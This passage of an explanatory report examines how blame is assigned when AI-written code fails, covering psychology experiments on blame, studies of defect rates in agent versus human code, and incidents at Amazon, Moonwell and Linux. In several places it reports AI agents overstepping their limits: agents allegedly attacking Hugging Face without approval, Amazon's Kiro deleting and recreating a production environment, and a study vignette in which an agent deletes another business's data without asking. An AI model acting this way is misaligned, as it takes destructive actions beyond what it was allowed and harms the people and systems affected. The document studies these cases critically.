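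Courts may also be becoming more open to claims about software design. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* discusses *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court allowed negligence and product-liability claims over an algorithm's design to go forward. The decision did not determine whether the company was liable.

In another pending case, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. The court may have to decide how AB 316 applies to agents that act without approval. Because nobody approved the attack, the court won't have to decide how much an approval like Ravi's should count.

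## How observers assign blame to people and machines

Intuitions about blame influence jurors and the manager who decides whether Ravi keeps his job. Psychologists study these intuitions by giving people short stories about accidents and asking how much each party was to blame. The answers show how people judge, which may differ from what anyone deserves, so Ravi may not deserve the blame for the double charge even if most people would give it to him.

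No published experiment seems to have asked people to divide the blame for a failure in AI-written code. Camargo asks whether people would attribute such code the same way after a success and after a failure, and points out that existing studies of programmers can't show this. The closest evidence comes from stories about cars, bank hacking and a shared web server.

### When both drivers make a mistake

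*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies, mostly about cars with two drivers. The first driver steers, and the second has to step in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine. In the main story, the first driver heads straight for a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies, although swerving would have killed nobody. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

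*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 American participants. These ratings combine blame and causation.

| Who drives and who monitors | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives, a person monitors | 74 | 74 |
| A person drives, a machine monitors | 78 | 53 |
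| A machine drives, a person monitors | 57 | 73 |
| A machine drives, a machine monitors | 68 | 69 |

A human driver's blame rating was about the same whether the partner was a person or a machine. A machine's blame rating was at least ten points lower when its partner was a person, so participants seem to have excused the machine rather than judged the person more harshly. Participants rated people and machines as about equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable doesn't explain the difference. When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian for no reason, the blame rating was 84 for a machine and 87 for a person.

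The effect varied a lot between studies. People scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two. The gap fell to 11 points in a study of 375 participants that presented the story as a newspaper article, and to 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. The last figure is probably the best guide to the general public. Awad and Levine warn that juries might be too lenient with carmakers, but a gap of 2.6 points gives that warning little support.

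*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The paper compares a car that drives itself with a person who drives alone, so its finding doesn't contradict the studies of shared control. But it differs from the second study by Awad and Levine, in which a lone human driver and a fully automated car each scored 76 for failing to swerve.

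The double-charge case most resembles the one in which a machine drives the car and a person monitors it. The agent left out the key, and Ravi, whose job was to catch mistakes, didn't notice. If the car results apply to software, observers will blame Ravi somewhat more than the agent, and they will blame the agent less than they would if another AI had approved its code.

Observers may blame Ravi even if he had no real chance of catching the flaw. In the second car study, the occupant of a fully automated car scored about 33 for a crash, despite having no part in the driving. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* explains that people who supervise automation for long periods lose track of what it is doing and react too slowly. A reviewer with forty pull requests has a similar problem, and blaming him anyway creates a moral crumple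 zone.

### Who chose the method

Blame also depends on how much control people think each party had. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They varied how much the AI decided for itself, with just over 50 participants for each version. Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

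| What happened | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose hacking, participants gave the person a blame score of 94. They therefore blamed a person more than an AI for choosing to hack.

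Dana asked for retries and the agent chose how to write them, so by this pattern observers would blame the agent more than Dana. The effect is probably weaker in her case, because hacking is a deliberate crime and nobody thinks the agent meant to charge shoppers twice. When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foreseeability (26% of responses) more often than autonomy (20%).

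Other programmers may judge Dana more harshly than the public would. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who evaluated scenes of an AI misbehaving also faulted the person using it in every scene, and those with more experience using AI often blamed poor prompting.

Omar chose both the goal and the number, so he appears to have had complete control. Ravi seems to have had control too, since he could have refused the change. Anyone who sees only his approval will overestimate his control, and mentioning his queue should reduce the blame they assign him.

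The difference between the car and hacking results may come from the person's role. The second driver had the job of catching the machine's mistakes, while the user in the hacking stories only gave an instruction. In one version of the hacking story, the user also left the AI unsupervised, and the AI's developer had skipped security tests. Participants blamed that user less than the one in the original story, probably because they could also blame the developer. They judged the developer to be about as much a cause as the AI.

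The number of parties in a story affects blame even when nothing else changes. Carro and Lagnado told one group that the AI was a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although participants rated each party separately and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Readers might therefore blame Dana less if an incident report lists the agent, its model and its test suite as separate contributors, even though the list adds no evidence in her favour.

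### Where the AI's blame goes

An AI agent can't be legally at fault, but many people blame it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself, before teaching them any rules about compensation. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of the two stories they read.

In one story, which is fairly close to a software failure, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a web server and asks it to fix his slow website. He doesn't mention that a neighbour's electronics shop keeps its data there too. The agent finds the disk full, assumes old orders no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. The neighbour, who had ignored advice to label the files and turn on backups, loses $100,000. The AI received some of the fault in 37% of the answers to this story.

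Three people who read a story about a leaked manuscript all began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked for a new division. The three people reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second person | 12% | 47% | 41% |
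| Third person | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first person gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and blamed the victim and the user more.

In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. This figure counts the second person's answer as a shift of blame away from the company, which is right only if the company should take all the blame the AI had received. 27% of the answers gave the user or the victim more blame than proportional scaling would. So if the shop's lawyers explain that the agent can't be at fault, some of its blame may move to Dana, or to the shop as the vendor's customer, instead of to the vendor.

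Another result from the same experiment is more favorable to Ravi. Participants also answered whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. Among parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, the one with more "yes" answers received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. So people do consider what somebody was able to do, at least when a researcher describes it in one line, but Ravi's approval record contains no such description.

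### Knowing how it ended

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with a story about a physician who chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision better when the operation succeeded than when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases.

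This bias makes Ravi, Omar and the agent all look worse. Ravi may have approved thirty-nine other changes just as quickly that morning, and nobody will question those. If every payment had taken under two seconds, people would have thanked Omar for shortening the timeout. A reviewer who read the agent's loop before the failure might have called it tidy. A bad result can be fair evidence against someone when the observer doesn't know what that person knew, since careless reviews presumably let more defects through. Judging by the result becomes a bias when the observer already has that information and still rates the decision lower because it turned out badly.

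Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking participants about a city deciding whether to take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged the decision without knowing the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Other participants were told that the flood had happened, and a majority of them found the city negligent for not taking precautions.

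Ravi is most at risk from this bias, because the case against him depends on whether he should have seen the danger. The missing key seems easy to spot to someone who has just read about double charges. Omar faces the same problem if he relied on a commit message that said retries were safe. The agent's vendor is also at risk, because its engineers will seem to have overlooked an obvious test.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested a procedure meant to counteract hindsight bias, and it made no significant difference, so a warning at the start of an incident meeting may not help much. Showing the original pull request to developers who haven't heard about the incident is more promising, because the outcome can't influence their judgment. Neither of these older experiments involved a machine, so they can't show whether people judge an agent's decisions the same way.

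### Picking the rule-breaker as the cause

When several events were all necessary for a failure, people tend to call the abnormal one "the cause". Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser illustrated this in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants mostly agreed that the professor had caused the problem and mostly disagreed that the assistant had.

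Observers' knowledge affects which event they see as abnormal in the double charge. A payments engineer knows that a retry needs a key and will see the agent's omission as the cause. A manager who has never heard of request keys sees three weeks without problems followed by Omar's edit, and will see Omar as the cause. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people's preference for the later cause almost disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule. Omar's best defence is therefore to explain the rule about keys and show that he didn't break any rules himself.

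This tendency could count for or against Ravi. If the shop requires reviewers to test payment changes and he didn't, his approval stands out. If everybody approves short, tested changes within minutes, his approval looks normal, and observers may not see it as a cause. For the same reason, observers can overlook a careless habit that the whole team shares.

### From cars to code

A driver has a second or two to avoid a pedestrian, but Ravi could have put the pull request aside and asked a question. Observers may therefore think he had more control than the driver, and blame him more. The two drivers make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas the agent, Ravi and Omar did different things over three weeks. People may also be keener to find a culprit for a death than for a charge that the shop can refund.

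Awad and Levine expect similar patterns in other kinds of work, including medicine, with complications specific to each. The evidence so far is mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite one study that found similar blame for people and AI in healthcare, and another in which people held AI systems more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration. Observers can judge a doctor by professional standards that programmers lack, so their judgment of Ravi may depend more on what they imagine a review involves.

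The first two car studies date from 2017, when few people had worked with anything like a coding agent. Awad and Levine wondered whether the effect would last as machines became more familiar. In all of these experiments, strangers judged people in a story, whereas Ravi's manager knows him and the queue, and may have her own reasons for not wanting the queue brought up.

### How contributors see themselves

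Seo, Deldari and Mentis found in *Whose Code Is It?* (2026) that developers feel less ownership of code as an AI contributes more to it, but remain willing to be accountable for it. The 30 participants worked with AI coding assistants at three levels of autonomy. They felt less responsible at the medium and high levels than at the low one, though they still felt some responsibility, and they were about equally willing at all three levels to explain how they had made the code.

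Dana may therefore feel less responsible for the loop than if she had typed it, but still be ready to answer for it. The experiment measured what people said they would accept, and nobody had lost money. People could be less willing when an angry manager is questioning them.

Some programmers accept too much blame. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), participants often blamed problems on their own unclear prompts or technical mistakes, even when the AI tool was the source. One assumed at first that their own computer was at fault. Many also felt guilty about relying on the AI. If Dana says at the incident meeting that she should have written a better prompt, her statement is weak evidence that the prompt was the problem.

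Using AI may also harm an engineer's reputation. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate identical Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI help. They rated that engineer 9% less competent when they believed AI had helped. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) gives the average competence ratings as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. Ratings of the code hardly differed, at 7.02 and 6.90.

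Women's ratings dropped by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41, according to Dataconomy. In an interview for HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai said that men weren't penalised at all, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. All the engineers worked for the same company, according to an excerpt in Machine Learning Times, so the penalty may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The code in this experiment hadn't failed, so the result concerns reputation rather than blame. It still gives Dana a reason to delete the agent's co-author line before Ravi sees the commit. If the loop later fails, the failure will look like an ordinary human mistake in the record.

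## How wrong authorship labels distort measured defect rates

If developers commonly delete the co-author line, this could alter the measured defect rates of AI and human code. Researchers who take their labels from the same dataset still disagree about whether AI-written changes fail more often, so labels aren't the only difficulty.

### Conflicting results

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from popular GitHub projects and searched for later fixes that merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change. A person checked 60 of the repairs the model identified and found that 54 were correct, with the same error rate for agents' and people's work. Up to late June 2025, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests needed a repair (3.68%), compared with 95 of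 4,063 human ones (2.34%).

Some projects need more repairs than others, whoever writes the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore also compared the two groups within the 218 repositories that contained both, and found that the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents. The odds are the number of changes that needed a repair divided by the number that didn't. When repairs are this rare, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds for agents could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than twice as high. Agents' work needed about 13 more repairs per thousand merges.

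In the census by Khosravani and Mockus, by contrast, developers reverted most AI agents' commits less often than human commits. They reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, a coding tool that runs in a terminal, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Only the open-source agent OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

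For bug fixes made by people, Khosravani and Mockus also checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits preceded these fixes as often as chance would predict, the AI's share of those previous commits would match its share of all commits in the project. The actual share was only 0.33 times as large for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

A third study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, traced bugs back to matched samples of agent and human pull requests. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study used SZZ, which can't find the origin of a bug whose fix only adds code.

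### What each study counted

Much of the conflict may come from who makes the repairs. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the same agent made 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work and people made only 27.4%. People made 89.1% of the repairs to human work. The census measure counts only bug fixes made by people, so it misses most repairs to agents' work. Applying the same restriction to the pull requests gives:

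agents: 3.68% × 0.274 = 1.01%

people: 2.34% × 0.891 = 2.08%

The ratio falls from 1.57 to about 0.48, which is within the census's range of 0.33 to 0.56. The calculation is rough because the census counts commits and the shares come from a slightly longer period. But it shows that the same set of failures can make agents look either worse or better than people.

The two studies would also count the double charge differently. Dana's change went in on 14 September and Omar's on 5 October. If someone adds the request key by 14 October, the method with the 30-day limit counts a failure by the agent. If the repair comes a day later, the agent's change counts as sound. If someone only restores the old timeout, the repair belongs to Omar's change, which a person wrote. The census measure uses the last commit before the fix, which is Omar's for either repair, so it counts the failure against people.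 If an agent writes the fix, the census measure leaves the failure out.

Khosravani and Mockus call this measure their weakest evidence. Their data lack between 15% and 46% of the more recent commits, so there was often another commit between a fix and the one that seems to come just before it. The measure also assumes that people and agents work on the same files. If an agent mostly edits files that people rarely touch, its commits will seldom come just before a human fix, regardless of their quality.

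The studies also cover different agents doing different work. The 1.62 figure mostly describes Codex and Devin, because in the shared period Cursor had only four pull requests and Copilot had no repairs. The census figures are for Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider. New features make up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset, compared with 29.4% of people's, while Claude Code's direct commits are bug fixes more often than human commits are. The mix varies even within a single tool, with features accounting for 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its commits. A new feature probably offers more chances for a mistake than a small fix does, and comparing changes within a repository doesn't remove that difference.

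Merging habits also affect measured defect rates. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a researcher read 20 of Devin's later edits to its own code and judged that 14 continued the original work, either finishing the same task or doing the next in a series. An agent that merges early and finishes later may have more recorded repairs than a person who finishes before merging, even if users see the same number of bugs.

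Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by following 644,177 lines of code in 215 repositories until somebody changed them. Their hazard ratio compares how likely agents' and people's lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the agents' lines last longer. For Devin, the ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request counted once, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines counted once. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and few of those ever changed, so it dominated the per-line ratio.

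The choice of statistical method could also change the result. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories showed that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. But lines in the same project often change together. After Rahman and colleagues accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed Devin's code changing sooner, while one showed it lasting longer and 18 showed no clear difference. Nearly every analysis of the other agents estimated that their code lasted longer than people's, mainly because of Copilot.

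How long code lasts doesn't reliably show whether it is sound, since developers also change good code to extend it. Rahman and colleagues therefore used language models to label the reason for each change and corrected the labels for known errors. About one in four changes repaired a defect, whether the original code came from Devin (24.4%), the other agents (24.0%) or people (23.6%). These figures don't support a large difference in defects, but they are shares of later changes, so they can't be compared directly with the share of pull requests that needed a repair.

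### Problems that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied what problems AI commits introduce and how long those problems last. They used static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, to check the code before and after each of 302,600 commits that named an AI tool.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, with 484,366 issues in total. Most of these (89.3%) were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% could make a program fail or misbehave, and 4.7% concerned security. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

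Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the code. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. This suggests that developers usually remove such issues early or leave them alone, although the older and newer issues may come from different kinds of projects. About 86% of the reported issues in a sample checked by hand were real.

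The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people introduce fewer issues or remove them sooner. It also counts issues found by static analysis rather than failures. Static analysis would probably find nothing wrong with Dana's loop, which has no undefined variables and breaks no general rule about Python.

### When an agent's work counts as human

The human pull requests in the 3.68% and 2.34% comparison come from AIDev, which labels pull requests as human or agent mainly by visible signs of an agent. Ghaleb found open evidence of an agent in 5% of those labeled human. Rahman and colleagues found evidence of AI-written code or descriptions in an estimated 5.5%, based on a sample of 200. Neither figure includes pull requests where an agent left no trace.

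Suppose that a share *c* of the "human" group is really agents' work, and that this hidden work needs repairs as often as labelled agent work does. The measured human rate is then a mixture:

measured human rate = (1 − *c*) × true human rate + *c* × agent rate

Rearranging gives the true human rate:

true human rate = (measured human rate − *c* × agent rate) / (1 − *c*)

If 5% of the changes labeled human were actually written by agents, the true human rate is (2.34 − 0.05 × 3.68) / 0.95, or 2.27%, and the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate rises from 1.57 to 1.62. (This matches the odds ratio within repositories only by coincidence.) If 40% were written by agents, the true human rate is 1.45% and the ratio is 2.54.

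The 5% is a reasonable starting point for pull requests from early 2025. In late 2026, when more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests begin with an agent's draft, a researcher might face something closer to the 40% if few of those pull requests are labelled. In both cases, mislabelling makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of the difference between them.

Labels can also be wrong in the agent group. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, in which 6.2% were essentially a person's work. If that rate and the 5.5% both applied here, and mislabelled work needed repairs as often as other work by its true author, the corrected ratio would be 1.67.

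Simple bots could have a larger effect than hidden agents. An estimated 21% of the "human" pull requests in the sample of 200 came from automation, mostly programs that update a project's dependencies. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human group after noticing that automated agents had created some of them. If bots produced 21% of the human group in the repair study and their updates never needed a repair, people's repair rate would be 2.96% and the ratio would fall to 1.24. Bots hardly affected Rahman and colleagues' results because the study measured lines, and bots wrote only 676 of the 378,756 "human" lines.

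### Who hides the agent, and when

Unlabelled agent work may fail more or less often than labelled work. A developer who has rewritten and tested an agent's draft may regard the code as hers and remove the agent's credit, which hides some of the agents' best results. Another may remove it because he hasn't checked the code and fears that the maintainers would refuse it, which hides some of their worst.

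The table shows how either habit could change the 3.68% and 2.34% figures. The ratio compares all agent work, whether or not it was labelled, with work that people actually wrote.

| Hidden agent share of the "human" group | Repair rate of hidden work | People's true repair rate | Repair rate of all agent work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2.41% | 3.43% | 1.42 |
| 5% | 3.68% | 2.27% | 3.68% | 1.62 |
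| 5% | 5% | 2.20% | 3.80% | 1.73 |
| 40% | 1% | 3.23% | 2.48% | 0.77 |
| 40% | 3.68% | 1.45% | 3.68% | 2.54 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.57% | 4.27% | 7.5 |

With 5% hidden, agents do worse in every row. Even if none of the hidden work had ever needed a repair, the ratio would be 1.36. Under that assumption, the hidden share would have to reach about 16% before the gap disappeared. So if the known 5% is most of the hidden work, selective disclosure alone can't explain the difference that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

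With 40% hidden, the same measured rates could mean that agents' true defect rate is lower than people's or many times higher. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same mixture.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) suggests avoiding hidden agents by using only human code written before coding agents existed. But this would compare agents' changes from 2026 with human changes from, say, 2020, when projects had different tests, reviewers and tasks. Disclosure at commit time is better where a project can get it, though it removes the bias only if careful and careless developers both comply.

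### Errors that leave no commit, and outages blamed on AI

Defect studies that start from commits miss mistakes that an agent corrects before committing. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, had full transcripts for a 21,000-line program in which Claude wrote all the code and tests. Claude's tests later caught a real error before any commit in 14.3% of the cases where it generated code.

A study of the commit history would therefore overestimate how often Claude got the code right the first time, but it wouldn't necessarily underestimate how many errors reached users. There is no figure for people equivalent to the 14.3%, because they also correct mistakes before committing but rarely leave a transcript. The 14.3% also includes only errors that Claude's own tests could catch, so it would have excluded the double charge, since the agent's tests passed.

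Managers' reports are a much weaker guide to defect rates. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. In the survey, 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The article gives no comparable figure for human-written code.

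The 81% would not be surprising even if AI-written code were as reliable as human code. Suppose AI writes 40% of a company's changes and the company has three incidents caused by faulty changes. The chance that at least one involves an AI-written change is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With four incidents it is 87%. A large company has many incidents that could lead it to answer yes, and its answer also depends on whether anybody correctly identified the cause and the author.

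Commit messages that blame an AI tool have a similar weakness. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched GitHub for such messages and found 914 candidates to check by hand. Some were ambiguous. For example, "fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that Cursor had introduced the bugs or that it had found them. The researchers excluded a commit if the project's history didn't make the meaning clear. They used the remaining messages to catalogue the kinds of mistakes developers attribute to AI. These messages can't be used to estimate how common those mistakes are, because a developer who repairs an agent's bug may just write "fix bug".

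### Judging agents by what gets merged

Researchers commonly judge coding agents by how many of their pull requests get merged, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests for that paper to see whether the agent was the problem. In 35.7%, they found clear evidence of a technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as somebody having already solved the problem. They found no usable explanation for the remaining 33.1%.

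Other researchers found the same lack of explanations. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of the rejected pull requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejections and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of the pull requests, while only 22% had problems in the code.

Treating every rejection as a failure can change which agent looks better. In the dataset that Peralta and colleagues used, projects rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But 24.2% of Devin's sampled rejections were clear failures, compared with 47.8% of Codex's. Multiplying these figures gives clear failure rates of about 11% for Devin's pull requests and 14% for Codex's. If all the unexplained rejections were failures too, the rates would be about 25% and 24%. The large gap in merge rates is therefore weak evidence of which agent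 writes better code.

Counting merges can give an agent too much credit. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer committed changes directly. Most of this help concerned missing tests, configuration or project conventions rather than the main function of the code. Copilot needed help on 29 of its 49 merged pull requests, so its merge rate partly measures how willing reviewers were to help.

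A company that trained a model on these outcomes would build the same errors into the training signal. It would penalise the model for a sound change that duplicated somebody else's and reward it for a change that a reviewer had repaired. Dana's loop, merged without complaint, would count as good work. Peralta and colleagues recommend handling unexplained rejections separately or leaving them out, which for training would mean treating them as missing data.

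Developers who evaluate agents could also wait some weeks before counting a merge as a success. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week. Review time and the number of comments barely distinguished changes that would need a repair from those that wouldn't. The number of commits was a useful warning sign. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair. Dana's single commit would have raised no concern, and the loop would still have looked like a success after a week.

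## How misplaced blame changes what organisations fix

An organisation that blames the wrong contributor for a failure will probably fix the wrong thing. If the shop decides that Omar caused the double charges, it will restore the old timeout and leave the retry loop without a request key. If it blames the agent, it may ban agents, but a developer writing a retry by hand can leave out the key too. Amazon, the lending service Moonwell, the Linux kernel project and Microsoft have all had to explain incidents in which somebody suspected AI. In each case, some facts are settled and others rest on one party's word.

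### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper put the outage at 13 hours and, according to The Decoder, relied on four people familiar with the matter.

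Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It stressed that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was making the changes, but argues that a badly configured role could have caused the same trouble with any tool, or with none. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. If all this is right, the deletion and the permissions were both but-for causes, and each side has named one of them.

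A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon's briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" whose features included "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper saw both versions, and CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

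Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept, since the engineer would presumably not have made the mistake without the advice.

No public evidence shows who deleted the words or why. It may have been to correct an error or to avoid embarrassment. The note and the denial could both be accurate, because the note covered incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covered about a week of outages. If the author had kept the claim and added a sentence on why it was wrong, the engineers at the meeting could have judged for themselves.

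The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes outages in both the store and AWS to AI-assisted changes and poor review of AI-generated code. The entry is itself AI-generated, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. Anyone who counts such entries will still count this one as a failure of AI-written code, although Amazon says no AI-written code was involved.

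### Moonwell's co-author line

Moonwell lends cryptocurrency to people who deposit other cryptocurrency as security. On 15 February 2026, it activated a change to how it looks up prices. The token cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, so its dollar price should have been 1.12 times that of ether, or roughly $2,200. The new configuration left out the multiplication, so Moonwell priced cbETH at $1.12.

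Moonwell lets outsiders repay a borrower's debt and take the collateral when it no longer covers the loan. At the false price, a bot could repay about a dollar and receive a cbETH token worth $2,200. Bots took 1,096 cbETH this way, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unsecured loans. Its risk manager restricted new borrowing of cbETH within four minutes, but the seizures continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

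The commit message included the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", and many people online concluded that Claude had caused the loss. The line doesn't establish this. Rekt also concludes that "the AI made the error", although the specific contributions it lists for Claude, such as removing an unused import and handling a repeated price source, don't include the faulty formula. Claude may have written the formula, but nobody has published a record of who did.

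A more revealing contribution on the list is Claude's test that the reported price was greater than zero, which the price of $1.12 passed. A test that compared the price with the market would have failed at once, but neither Claude, GitHub's Copilot reviewer nor the human reviewers asked for one. Moonwell's token holders then approved the change with 99.1% of the vote, though probably few of them had checked the price formula.

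The security auditor who first blamed Claude later acknowledged that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and criticised the testing instead, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) also acknowledges that a human could have made it, but its title names only the AI-generated code error as the cause.

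Moonwell's borrowers also lost money, about $2.68 million across some 181 people according to its recovery proposal. The proposal offered about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months, and attributed the losses to the protocol, "not user error", according to MEXC. The "user" there is a customer, so the phrase can clear customers of blame. In Amazon's statements, the user is one of the company's own engineers, and attributing a failure to user error can clear the product instead.

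### A kernel patch with an unannounced author

The Linux case caused no known harm. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, submitted a patch that replaced one way of building a lookup table with another. He had reviewed and tested it, a maintainer accepted it, and it became part of version 6.15. In June 2025, Levin told a conference that a language model had written the whole patch, including its description (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*).

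Within hours, a reader noticed that the patch had also dropped `__read_mostly`, a marker that helps the kernel store rarely changed data efficiently. Losing it hardly matters, and another reader thought the change might be a slight improvement. But the patch description didn't mention the removal, and neither Levin nor the maintainer had noticed it.

The maintainer, who comments as nevets, wrote in *ReviewGPT* (nevets, 2025) that he had missed the deletion because he thought Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have lightly removed the marker without saying so. Levin had written the kernel's code for such tables, so he was an unusually good person to trust on this point, and the maintainer trusted him instead of checking the line. The maintainer added that he would have looked harder and caught the problem if he had known Levin had not written the patch. It is easy to believe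 he would have looked harder, but his claim that he would have caught the problem is less certain, because he made it after somebody had pointed out the deletion.

Levin asked why AI needed a special label when developers had been submitting tool-generated patches for over a decade. The maintainer replied that those developers name the tool in the patch description, and that he includes the script he used so others can check it. He called the missing marker a "red herring" and said the real problem was the lack of transparency.

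### Microsoft's dormant bug

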